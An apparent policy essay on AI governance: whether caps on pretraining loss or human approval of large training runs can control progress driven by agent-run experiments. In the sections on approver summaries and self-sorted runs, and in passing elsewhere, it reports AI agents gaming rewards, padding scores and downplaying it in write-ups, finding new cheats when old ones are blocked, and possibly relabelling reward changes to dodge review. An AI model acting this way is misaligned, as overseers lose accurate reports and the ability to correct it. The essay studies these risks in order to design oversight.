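Loss has practical advantages too. Engineers can forecast it, and they can measure it at a checkpoint before reinforcement learning begins. It also keeps falling after models have solved most of the questions on an ordinary benchmark. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (4 December 2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool". He also released Anthropic's own loss curve. But he sees three problems with using loss as a limit: it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and a cap would push them towards riskier training.

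### Improvement after pretraining

OpenAI's own models show how much a limit on loss can miss. 机器之心 reports the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, where higher is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

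Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on loss would have detected little of this progress, but it would have been more useful in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

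In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubt that a limit introduced now would hold back the most important step, the creation of a superhuman AI researcher. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training to turn one into such a researcher, which could then probably find ways to build more capable systems despite the limit.

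Kaplan also worries that companies would put small, cheap pretrained models through very intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one can teach a model to cheat for points. Kaplan supports this with results from automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which models with stronger pretraining behaved better. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better.

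Evidence from four models at one company is weak, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, which may be why it behaved well. Better pretraining may also leave monitors less to read, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, but thinks the monitors can improve along with the models. The evidence doesn't settle which kind of training is more dangerous, but it gives regulators reason to doubt that pushing work from one kind to the other would improve safety.

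### Manipulating and comparing the numbers

To pass a capability test by doing badly, a company has to weaken its product or lie. Kaplan points out that a worse pretraining loss does it almost no harm, because customers never see that figure. 机器之心 lists several ways he thinks a developer could raise the loss without harming the finished model. The developer could change how training winds down in its final steps, or train towards a goal other than predicting the next token, even without meaning to cheat.

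Even a crude method can easily change a model's measured loss. Suppose a developer trains a model to reserve a tenth of its probability for a token that never occurs. Every other probability falls by 10%, so the loss per token rises by −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, that is nearly the whole difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer's software could ignore the extra token when generating text, and users would notice no change.

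Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. They expect auditors to notice such a blatant case by reading the training code and data and giving the model a little extra training to bring out hidden ability. Subtler cases would be harder, partly because people may disagree about what counts as manipulation. For example, a new training objective might raise the measured loss and also be a real improvement.

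Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, with a total loss of 300. If the first splits it into 200 tokens and the second into 300, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, as Karpathy's loop does, removes this distortion.

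The developers would also have to use the same text. OpenAI measured loss on part of its own codebase and Anthropic used its own data, so comparing the November losses of their strongest internal models (0.732 and 0.225, respectively) doesn't show which company is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Even a single company's curve may have flaws. Don't Worry About the Vase reports concerns that OpenAI didn't correct for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its test set is small.

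Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of text. That seems right, as long as the text stays out of every company's training data. Comparison is then a smaller obstacle than post-training, which the measurement wouldn't cover with any set of text.

### Progress that a limit leaves unused

A limit on loss applies only to the model that would cross it, so the experiments that make such a model possible can continue. Each of the thousand small models in the sweep would have a much higher loss than a frontier model and would never come near the limit. Agents could keep finding improvements and storing them until the company was free to use them.

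Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If a developer triples its training efficiency while a limit is in force, it can triple the effective compute of its next run on the same chips once the limit ends. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods and give them to a developer that never accepted the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, with a reasonable third party judging compliance, because a temporary delay gives people more time and the developers could improve the rule later.

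Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The last measurement could reveal a productive campaign of small experiments before anyone trained a large model with its results. Larsen and colleagues would go further and limit pretraining research itself, so that fewer unused improvements build up.

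## Whether approving the large run is enough

A company could leave small experiments alone and rely on its control of the large run. A better data filter is only code until somebody trains a strong model with it, and people can refuse to do that. The strongest case for approving large runs and nothing else has four premises:

1. Small gains matter little until a strong model carries them.
2. Only a large pretraining run produces such a model.
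3. People approve every run of that kind.
4. The approver can judge what the accumulated changes will do.

If these premises hold, agents can run ten thousand tests a night and people still decide whether the results are ever used. The policy also takes little of people's time, because they need to do a careful review only a few times a year. But it fails if any of the premises is false. If models can improve without a large run, the approver never sees the improvement. And an approver who can't tell what the changes will do won't know when to veto a run.

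### The case for pretraining as the decisive step

Pachocki supports the first two premises. He argues that the methods developers use are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he similarly describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought.

Recent models fit this view fairly well. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, in a year of rapid progress. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November combines a sharp drop in loss with a clear jump in ability over Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The runs have also grown. Bu's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that Astra was the company's first model trained on more than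 100,000 GPUs.

Brockman also says that OpenAI had spent months writing "skills", instructions that showed its models the right way to do things inside the company. With Astra, a stronger model, the skills made performance worse, because the model found better ways of working than the ones people had prescribed. If an agent had spent those months refining the skills, the next model would have made its many small improvements worthless.

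Gains in the training recipe are different because a developer can carry them into the next model. But they too take effect only when a training run uses them, so someone defending large-run approval only has to show that people control that run.

### How a trained model improves without new pretraining

A developer can make a model much better without a new pretraining run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed this in its January 2025 report on its R1 models. It took a model it had already pretrained and gave it reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this training took 101,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of what it had used for pretraining.

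Reinforcement learning can do this because the model already solves some of the problems occasionally, and with training, a method that worked once in fifty tries may work most of the time. In that sense Pachocki is right that the ability was already there. But a model that breaks into a bank's systems in half its attempts is much more dangerous than one that succeeds once in a thousand.

Fine-tuning and better tools can also improve a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such methods and sorts them into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. It compares them by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute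 to get the same improvement. If a method has a gain of 5 on a task, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that uses it performs that task about as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that doesn't.

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, and a method with a gain of 20 on one benchmark may not help on another. Developers have also built many of these methods into their standard training since 2023, so they can't get the same gains again.

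A user can get more from a model with no training at all, by giving it more computation for each task. The simplest way is to let it try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 87%. The user still needs some way to recognise the right answer. DeepSeek's model could partly do without one, as its exam score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when it answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer.

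The returns from extra inference computation diminish quickly. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that charts of these gains usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the computation. A straight line therefore means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. Even crude repetition produces such lines, so they are weak evidence that a model reasons efficiently. An attacker with a large budget might still be willing to pay for the extra computation.

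### Large-scale post-training

Post-training took little compute in the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed, but it has since become a major use of compute. xAI reported in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that this shift caused the faster rise. The large difference in ability between GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss, is stronger evidence that it did.

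The premise that only a large pretraining run can produce a strong model is therefore false. The defender can fix this by requiring people to approve large reinforcement-learning runs too. OpenAI's guidelines on safety documentation already do this, and a reinforcement-learning run that uses as many chips as pretraining is about as easy to notice.

DeepSeek's results also partly support the defender. When the company applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a much smaller pretrained model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, the model reached only 47% on the same exam. The result of post-training evidently depends on the starting model. However, the small model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on solutions that R1 had written. A strong model was still necessary, but once it existed, a short run could pass much of its ability to a weaker one.

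The approver could also account for later improvements when approving the run. If post-training and tools might improve a model as much as ten times the compute would, the approver could hold a 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run to the standard for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. This is sensible, but the factor has to cover methods that nobody has discovered yet, and it will be out of date if agents discover them quickly. It also has to remain adequate for as long as the weights exist. *We're not ready*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that stolen weights could become more dangerous as people find new ways to enhance them, which no later approval would prevent.

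Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the pretraining run that mattered most has already happened. If Pachocki is closer to the truth, existing models will level off and the next large run will matter a great deal. The argument that approving the large run is enough depends on this second possibility, which nobody has shown to be true.

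### Which runs count as large

Whether people approve every run that produces a strong model depends partly on which runs the company requires them to approve. Compute is an unreliable way to choose those runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would have looked like a mid-sized experiment in a list of jobs.

OpenAI had a similar difficulty with monitoring. Until the summer of 2026, it concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, the tier below Astra. Because the new rule depends on the model's capability and access to tools, it covers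 short runs as well as long ones.

A company could draw the boundary for approval in the same place and require a decision before any run that trains a strong model. This would catch reinforcement learning and fine-tuning runs that use little compute. But agents can start a great many such runs, and the approvers would again have too many proposals to read, which the policy was supposed to prevent. A narrower definition of "large" would reduce that workload but let some of these runs go ahead without approval.

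### How much compute goes to experiments

Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, other research and unreleased models.

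If compute is still divided similarly, refusing every final run would leave more than half of a developer's research compute in use. The figures are an outside estimate for one company, from before agents ran much of the research. "Experiments" here also includes large test runs and big unreleased models that a careful company would want to approve too, so the share of compute outside the approver's control is smaller than the share outside final runs.

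The defender can accept all this and reply that experiments are harmless until somebody uses the results. That is fair for ablations on toy models, but less convincing for experiments that train the company's best existing model, since these may themselves produce a stronger model.

After a refusal, the developer also still has the chips it paid for, and researchers have a long list of other things to try. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how quickly the work moves.

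### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran model-written code during training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. After a security incident involving its own AI agents, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it tested and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

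Some research resumed under the new controls, but in mid-August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It continued smaller-scale training, partly to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how the model would behave before starting the large run. Small runs should be allowed during a pause because the approver needs their results. But a small run that shows whether a training method is safe may also show how to make the method work better.

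Astra-class compute fell 59.2% in the week after OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the change. If a is their share, the increase elsewhere has to equal 85% of the Astra-class decline:

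0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives a ≈ 0.255. For every 100 GPUs in use beforehand, the allocation changed roughly as follows:

| Models | Before | Following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI describes the pattern as "consistent with substitution" of other training and experiments for the restricted work, and says researchers had reported finding other uses for the compute. The company had no comparison group, and other teams might have increased their use that week anyway.

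The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures. The drop after 7 August was therefore partly a drop in safety testing, and the work that replaced it wasn't necessarily a substitute for ordinary Astra research. OpenAI goes beyond its own data when it concludes that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", because one week at one company can't establish a general rule. Still, one would expect this of a business with expensive chips and eager researchers.

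The GPU counts are also a poor measure of progress. An hour spent training a weaker model may teach researchers less about Astra than an hour spent on Astra. If the restriction was meant to keep a possibly dangerous model out of insecure environments, it seems to have worked, because the Astra work that could not meet the new standard stopped. There is little evidence in these figures that it slowed AI research as a whole.

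### The modelled effect of Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which implies that continued research recovers about 94% of the lost time.

The estimate assumes that research doesn't stop. The group's forecasting model measures progress by effective compute, which is a developer's total accumulated training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its current methods. Delaying pretraining slows the growth of accumulated compute for a while, but efficiency keeps improving because agents and people continue to run experiments.

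A rough calculation shows why the result is so small. The growth rates here are illustrative and aren't the AI Futures Project's own:

- Suppose accumulated training compute quadruples every year, and all training stops for six weeks. A year after the stop began, the developer has about 4% less accumulated compute than it would have had.
- Suppose methods also become ten times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 40-fold a year, or about 1% a day.
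- At 1% a day, the developer makes up the missing 4% in about four days.

The loss shrinks because later training is much larger than what the developer would have done in those six weeks. Moving the idle chips to useful experiments would shrink it further. Slower progress in methods would lengthen the delay.

This type of model is biased because it applies every new method to all past training, whereas a developer has to train again to benefit from something like a better data filter. A six-week hold on pretraining prevents that. This type of model also treats training as a steady flow, although a frontier model arrives all at once. If the next model is six weeks late, researchers spend six more weeks working with its weaker predecessor. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the delay "by a small amount", and this may be part of the reason.

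Amodei considers six weeks very substantial partly because he is comparing it with the short gap between leading US companies. A six-week delay could make Anthropic lose customers or its place at the front even if it barely changes when the world reaches dangerous capabilities. But the two views do conflict on how much of the delay research can recover. Amodei expects research to make up "far from all" of it, which is hard to reconcile with 94% unless most of the recovery comes long after the next model is finished.

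Neither side has a measured result. Amodei has given no calculation, and the forecasters' median depends on how fast methods improve, which is very uncertain. Related modelling in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) suggests that holding back the newest model causes less delay than one might expect when research continues with a model only slightly behind it.

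Anthropic also had purposes other than delay, however. A refusal that gains the world three days may still be worthwhile if the weights are much harder to steal in January than they would have been in November.

### What an approver learns from the agents' summary

Even complete control over large runs is of limited use if the approver can't judge the recipe. Suppose agents ran 3,000 experiments and the developer adopted 300 of the resulting changes. A twenty-page summary of about 10,000 words would have just over three words per experiment. The agent writing it would have to leave out almost everything, and the approver would be relying on that summary to judge the agent's own work.

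This can go wrong even when an agent isn't deceptive. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents repeated nearly identical runs in search of a lucky score and then barely mentioned it in their write-ups. An approver could correct for that by asking for the raw logs, as long as software outside the agents' control recorded them. Automated research may even have an advantage over human research here, because a program can easily record every run an agent starts, while human teams seldom write down every idea they abandon.

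The harder problem is that the experiments may never have measured what the approver cares about. If all 3,000 of them scored loss or success on programming problems, an honest and complete summary will show that the new recipe trains more efficiently, but not whether the finished model will hide its mistakes. Human researchers' summaries of their own work have the same limitation, but agents optimise very persistently for the score they are given, and they can adopt hundreds of changes before anyone thinks to measure something else.

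Changes can also interact. Three hundred changes form 44,850 pairs alone, far too many to test one by one. A more practical check is to train a smaller model with the whole recipe and examine it. This tests the combined effect at one size and would catch many serious faults, but it would miss an interaction that appears only in a larger model.

An approver can check the agents' work by having independent engineers repeat a random sample. If the agents have misreported 6 of the 300 changes, a sample of 30 has about a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has about a 91% chance. Finding one would be a good reason to postpone the run and check the rest more closely. If only one change is misreported, even a sample of 100 would miss it two times out of three.

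A single bad component can matter. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A summary could truthfully say that nearly all the environments are sound without warning the approver about the flawed one.

The defender's best reply is that the approver should judge the model itself rather than try to predict its behavior from the changes. If the company tests the model at checkpoints, it can stop the run when the model behaves badly, even if nobody knows which of the 300 changes was responsible. This is better than reading summaries, but the weights already exist by the first checkpoint, and the tests have to be good enough to find a problem that nobody predicted. The claim that an approver can judge the accumulated changes beforehand is the weakest of the four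 premises, and it gets weaker as agents contribute more of the recipe.

### What approval of the large run secures

Requiring human approval for the large run is still useful. The approver can insist on security, clean data and monitoring without forecasting what the model will be able to do. These conditions apply to every change in the recipe, including changes that no person has read about.

Refusing the large run also keeps the developer from combining its newest methods with its largest supply of compute, and so from producing the model that would benefit most from both. Some of the stored improvements may be useless without that run, particularly those that help only at large scale. A named executive is also responsible for the decision, so employees and outside evaluators have someone to question if it goes wrong.

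Requiring human approval only for pretraining doesn't give people control over how fast AI improves. Requiring it for large reinforcement-learning runs too closes the most obvious gap, but agents could still improve existing models through cheaper training and better tools, and they could keep collecting methods for the next large run the company approves.

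## Which small runs still need a human decision

To control this cheaper training, a developer needs a way to pick out the small runs that deserve a person's attention, and compute is a poor guide. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The model uses a trillion weights per token, and the engineer fine-tunes it on ten million tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, the run needs:

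6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 42 H100-hours, or $83, the cost of ten minutes of a senior reviewer's time. Now suppose an agent tries 500 learning rates (settings for how far each correction moves the weights) on a small model, using eight chips for six hours each time. The sweep uses about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 600 times as much as the fine-tune, and the likely worst outcome is that the company wastes $48,000. A limit on total compute could easily flag the sweep and miss the fine-tune. A limit on single jobs could barely separate them, because each run in the sweep is about the same size as the fine-tune.

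A run's size is a better indicator of what the resulting model can do when the run starts from random weights, because a model with five minutes of training can't do much. Size is least informative when the run starts from a model that someone has already spent months training.

Five other criteria for requiring human approval look more promising: how capable the model is, changes to its goals or safeguards, deliberate training of a dangerous ability, access to outside systems or sensitive data, and plans to use the model for research or to train other models. Regulators in biology, nuclear power and medicine have long classified work by similar criteria.

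### How older rules sort experiments

Institutions that receive money from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH, for work on recombinant DNA must follow its guidelines. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA together. The guidelines divide experiments into three broad groups:

- Some need approval beforehand. For example, a local biosafety committee must approve work that alters organisms known to cause human disease.
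- Some need only notice. The scientist files a registration form when the work starts, and the committee reviews it afterwards.
- Some are exempt, such as work on DNA that stays outside cells and viruses and has no means of entering them.

Size plays a small part in deciding which experiments need approval. Growing more than 10 litres of culture requires the committee's approval. But giving a microbe resistance to a drug may require approval from the director of NIH, even for a single test tube, if the microbe isn't known to acquire the resistance naturally and the result could make a disease harder to control. In that case, NIH must also publish the proposal and allow at least 15 days for comment.

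Operators of US nuclear plants largely decide for themselves which changes and tests need the regulator's approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, an operator can alter a plant or run a test without prior approval if doing so requires no change to the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online copy of the rule, lists them. Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. Two concern new possibilities, such as a type of accident that nobody has evaluated. The last two protect the limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material and the methods that engineers use to analyse safety.

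An operator that goes ahead without approval must write down why none of the criteria applies, and must send the NRC a summary of such changes and tests at least every 24 months.

*Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)* (2017), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers changes to medical devices already on sale. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must file an application called a 510(k) and wait for clearance before selling the altered device. This includes improvements, so a change meant to make a device much safer probably needs a new application. Good test results don't remove the requirement if the manufacturer's risk assessment found that the change could have a significant effect.

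The device and nuclear rules treat accumulated changes differently. FDA tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the last version FDA cleared, so a series of small changes can eventually require an application. A nuclear operator compares each change with a safety report that already includes its earlier changes under the rule. In principle, an operator could make many minimal increases in risk in a row, although the limits on the barriers would stop some of them. FDA's method suits automated research better because agents can make hundreds of small changes between human decisions.

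### Where the comparison fails

The older rules assume that people propose experiments at a human pace. During NIH's 15 days for comment, one agent could complete 4,320 five-minute runs. In the 24 months between a nuclear operator's reports, it could complete about 210,000, and the developer would probably have replaced its models several times.

People also know much more about the older hazards than about those of AI training. NIH sorts organisms into four risk groups, according to how ill they make healthy adults and whether treatment exists. A scientist needs NIH approval to work with genes for a toxin that kills half of the animals exposed to less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. A nuclear operator has a safety report describing the accidents that engineers have analysed. AI developers have no comparable list of ways training can go wrong, and nobody can measure how much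 training on a reward signal it takes to make a model dishonest.

Even so, biologists find this sorting difficult. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process" and warns that combining sequences can produce an organism more dangerous than any of their sources. A training recipe with 300 interacting changes presents a similar problem, and people have much less experience with it.

Enforcement differs too. An institution that breaks NIH's rules can lose its funding, so the scientist who signs the registration form has a good reason to fill it in honestly. An AI agent has no grant or career to lose, so a developer that borrows this system would have to hold a named person responsible for what the agent declares.

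### Five grounds other than size

The model's strength matters because a mistake in training a weak model usually produces another weak model. When a run starts from existing weights, a developer can judge strength by the starting checkpoint. A cautious developer would assume that a copy of the strongest model remains as strong as the original until tests show otherwise. Similarly, NIH recommends that scientists working with DNA from several sources initially assume that each sequence works as it did in its original host. OpenAI already uses a model's capability to decide which reinforcement-learning runs to monitor.

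The model's strength alone is too broad a reason to require human approval, because researchers at a frontier developer start many routine runs from the strongest model, for instance to resume after a crash or to check that new chips work. Strength is more useful when combined with the other grounds. The stronger the model, the smaller the change that should require a person's approval.

A change to a model's goals or rewards may take one line of code and no extra compute. Safeguards include the tests that researchers use to judge a model, as well as the filters and monitors around it. The nuclear rule sets a sensible precedent, since an operator generally has to ask before switching to an unapproved method of safety analysis. Likewise, an agent that may edit the training code should need permission to edit the code that scores the result. As with FDA's treatment of improvements, a reward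 intended to make a model more honest deserves a human decision because it could have the opposite effect if it goes wrong.

Small changes to a reward can also add up. Suppose an agent keeps raising the weight on short answers by 5%, and the company sends any increase above 25% to a person. If the software compares each version with the previous one, no change goes to a person, and after twenty changes the weight is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times its original value. Under FDA's method, the software compares each version with the last one a person approved, so the fifth change goes to a person (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

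Some runs are meant to produce a dangerous ability. For example, safety testers may train a model to break into computers to find out what a thief could do with the weights. Whoever designs the run knows its purpose, so the company can reasonably require them to declare it. But a declared purpose doesn't cover side effects. A model trained on ordinary programming problems may also get better at finding security holes. The FDA asks manufacturers to look for unintended consequences as well as intended ones. An AI developer can do some of this checking before training, but it often needs to test the trained model to be sure.

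Access to outside systems can cause harm during a run, whatever the model learns. The company should consider the agent's access as well as the model's, because the agent may be very capable even when it is training a toy model. Even a tiny model can memorise sensitive data, such as patients' records, and repeat it to someone who has no right to see it.

A model that will do research or train other models can spread its faults. If it scores other models' answers, a bias in its scoring can affect all of them. Gene drives, which are genetic elements that pass to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, spread in a loosely similar way. NIH requires more than the lowest level of containment for work with organisms that carry them, however small the experiment.

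People may not know at the start of a run how they will use the result. Someone might train a model as a quick test and find a month later that it is good at grading answers. Under the device rules, a major change in intended use requires a new application even if the device stays the same. A developer could similarly require a human decision when someone first gives an experimental model a job in research or training.

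### The grounds applied to six runs

The verdicts in this table are original analysis and not any company's policy. The compute figures are illustrative.

| Run | Compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute ablation on a toy model | about 10¹⁷ FLOP | Standing permission |
| 500-run sweep of learning rates on a small model | about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP | Standing permission |
| Short reinforcement-learning run that makes the strongest model work longer unaided | about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | Prior approval |
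| Fine-tune that removes the strongest model's refusals for a safety test | about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Prior approval |
| Small change to the reward signal of the next main model | about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for one test | Prior approval of the change, but not of each test |
| Small model trained on the strongest model's outputs | about 2 × 10²² FLOP, mostly to generate the text | Prior approval of the dataset, then standing permission |

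The five-minute ablation normally meets none of the five grounds, and a person would learn almost nothing by reading the proposal, but the company should still log it. If the agent wanted to train the toy model on patients' records, the run would need approval despite its small size. Similarly, an exemption under NIH's guidelines can remove the need for the local committee's approval, but it doesn't override the rules on drug resistance, the deadliest toxins or experiments on people.

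The sweep uses more compute than anything else in the table but needs the least thought. Its 500 runs differ in one number, and the agent can list every value beforehand. A manager may want to approve the $48,000, but that is a budget decision. If the sweep were on the company's strongest model, a person should approve it once as a whole, since reading 500 nearly identical proposals would add nothing.

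The reinforcement-learning run might use 256 chips for half a day, but it changes what the company's strongest model does. It trains the model to work longer without help, which an automated researcher needs to do and customers also want. People have fewer natural occasions to check on a model that works for eight hours at a stretch than on one that stops every hour, though many researchers will see the run as ordinary product development. The person approving it should know how secure the sandbox is and which tests the model must pass before anyone uses it for research.

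Repeating that run with a different random starting point shouldn't require a new decision. Under NIH's guidelines, a scientist can skip another review by the director if the experiment is equivalent to one the director has already approved and no relevant new information has emerged. New information matters for AI too, so if the model got out of its sandbox during the first run, the company should not treat the second as routine.

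Even when a run removes a model's refusals only for a safety test, anyone who copies the weights gets a very capable model that helps with requests the original would have refused. The approver should decide where to store the weights, who can use them and when to delete them. The decision should be quick, because delays would discourage people from running safety tests. The approval could also cover the same team repeating the procedure on later checkpoints of the same model under the same conditions.

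Agents can test the change to the reward signal on small models without asking. A person should decide whether to use it in the next main model, even if every test went well, because a reward for brevity may teach a large model to leave out its mistakes when a small model showed no sign of this. The person who controls adoption could make this decision.

The hardest case is a small "student" model trained on the outputs of the strongest model, its "teacher". The student can be capable despite its size, as DeepSeek showed by passing much of R1's ability to a far smaller model this way, and it may lack the teacher's safeguards. One dataset can train hundreds of students, so it makes sense for a person to approve the dataset once, after checking which subjects it covers and which model wrote it. Using a student later to monitor other models needs a separate decision. Even with these checks,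 a teacher could pass on habits that nobody would notice by reading a sample of its answers.

### When agents sort their own runs

If agents propose thousands of runs, they will usually be the first to say which grounds for human review apply. They may misunderstand the grounds or learn to describe runs in ways that avoid review.

Human engineers have had trouble with this kind of sorting too. Southern California Edison used 10 CFR 50.59 to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant without prior approval. Steam generators are large heat exchangers that use the reactor's heat to turn water into steam. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the work began in 2009 on one reactor and in 2010 on the other. In January 2012 a new generator developed a small leak. KPBS, a San Diego broadcaster, reports that the leak led to the discovery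 of unusual damage to hundreds of tubes, and that the plant never restarted. The NRC later attributed the damage to vibration caused by design changes.

Members of Congress and public interest groups questioned the use of the rule, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated whether the company should have asked for a licence amendment. The office found that there was "no assurance" the NRC had been right to conclude in 2009 that no amendment was necessary, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A former NRC regional official told investigators that the company should have requested one.

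An amendment might not have prevented the damage, because NRC inspectors had reviewed the company's evaluation of the replacement and missed its shortcomings. After its own review, NRC (2015) defended the rule as appropriate for replacing large components. The NRC was partly judging its own conduct, but even on its account, the case shows how much can depend on whether engineers classify a change as minor.

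Agents are likely to exploit such a system more persistently than engineers would. The nine agents in Anthropic's campaign found new ways to cheat after researchers blocked the old ones. In Vaid's experiments, telling agents how acceptance worked increased cheating. If an agent knows that changes to the reward signal go to a person for review, it may describe such a change as a formatting fix.

The best defence is to rely less on the agent's description. Software can establish many of the relevant facts from the job itself:

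| Ground | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the model | Which weights the run starts from | How much stronger the result might be |
| Goals, rewards or safeguards | Whether the run changes reward, filter or monitoring code | Whether the change could matter |
| Dangerous ability | Whether the training data has a hazard label | What the run is for |
| Outside systems or sensitive data | Network permissions and the list of datasets | Whether harmless-looking data becomes sensitive in combination |
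| Research or training of others | Which later jobs load the weights | What people intend to do with them |

The agent could then move a run into a stricter category but never into a looser one. This would prevent the simplest tricks, though an agent could still write a new reward into a file that the software doesn't recognise as reward code. For the judgements in the last column, the company could use a separate AI reviewer that never sees the proposing agent's argument for the run, and send doubtful cases to a person.

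Random checks would help find systematic misclassification, just as repeating a sample of experiments can expose misreported results. If agents put 1% of a day's 10,000 runs in the wrong category, people who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but they would usually miss a single dangerous run among the 10,000.

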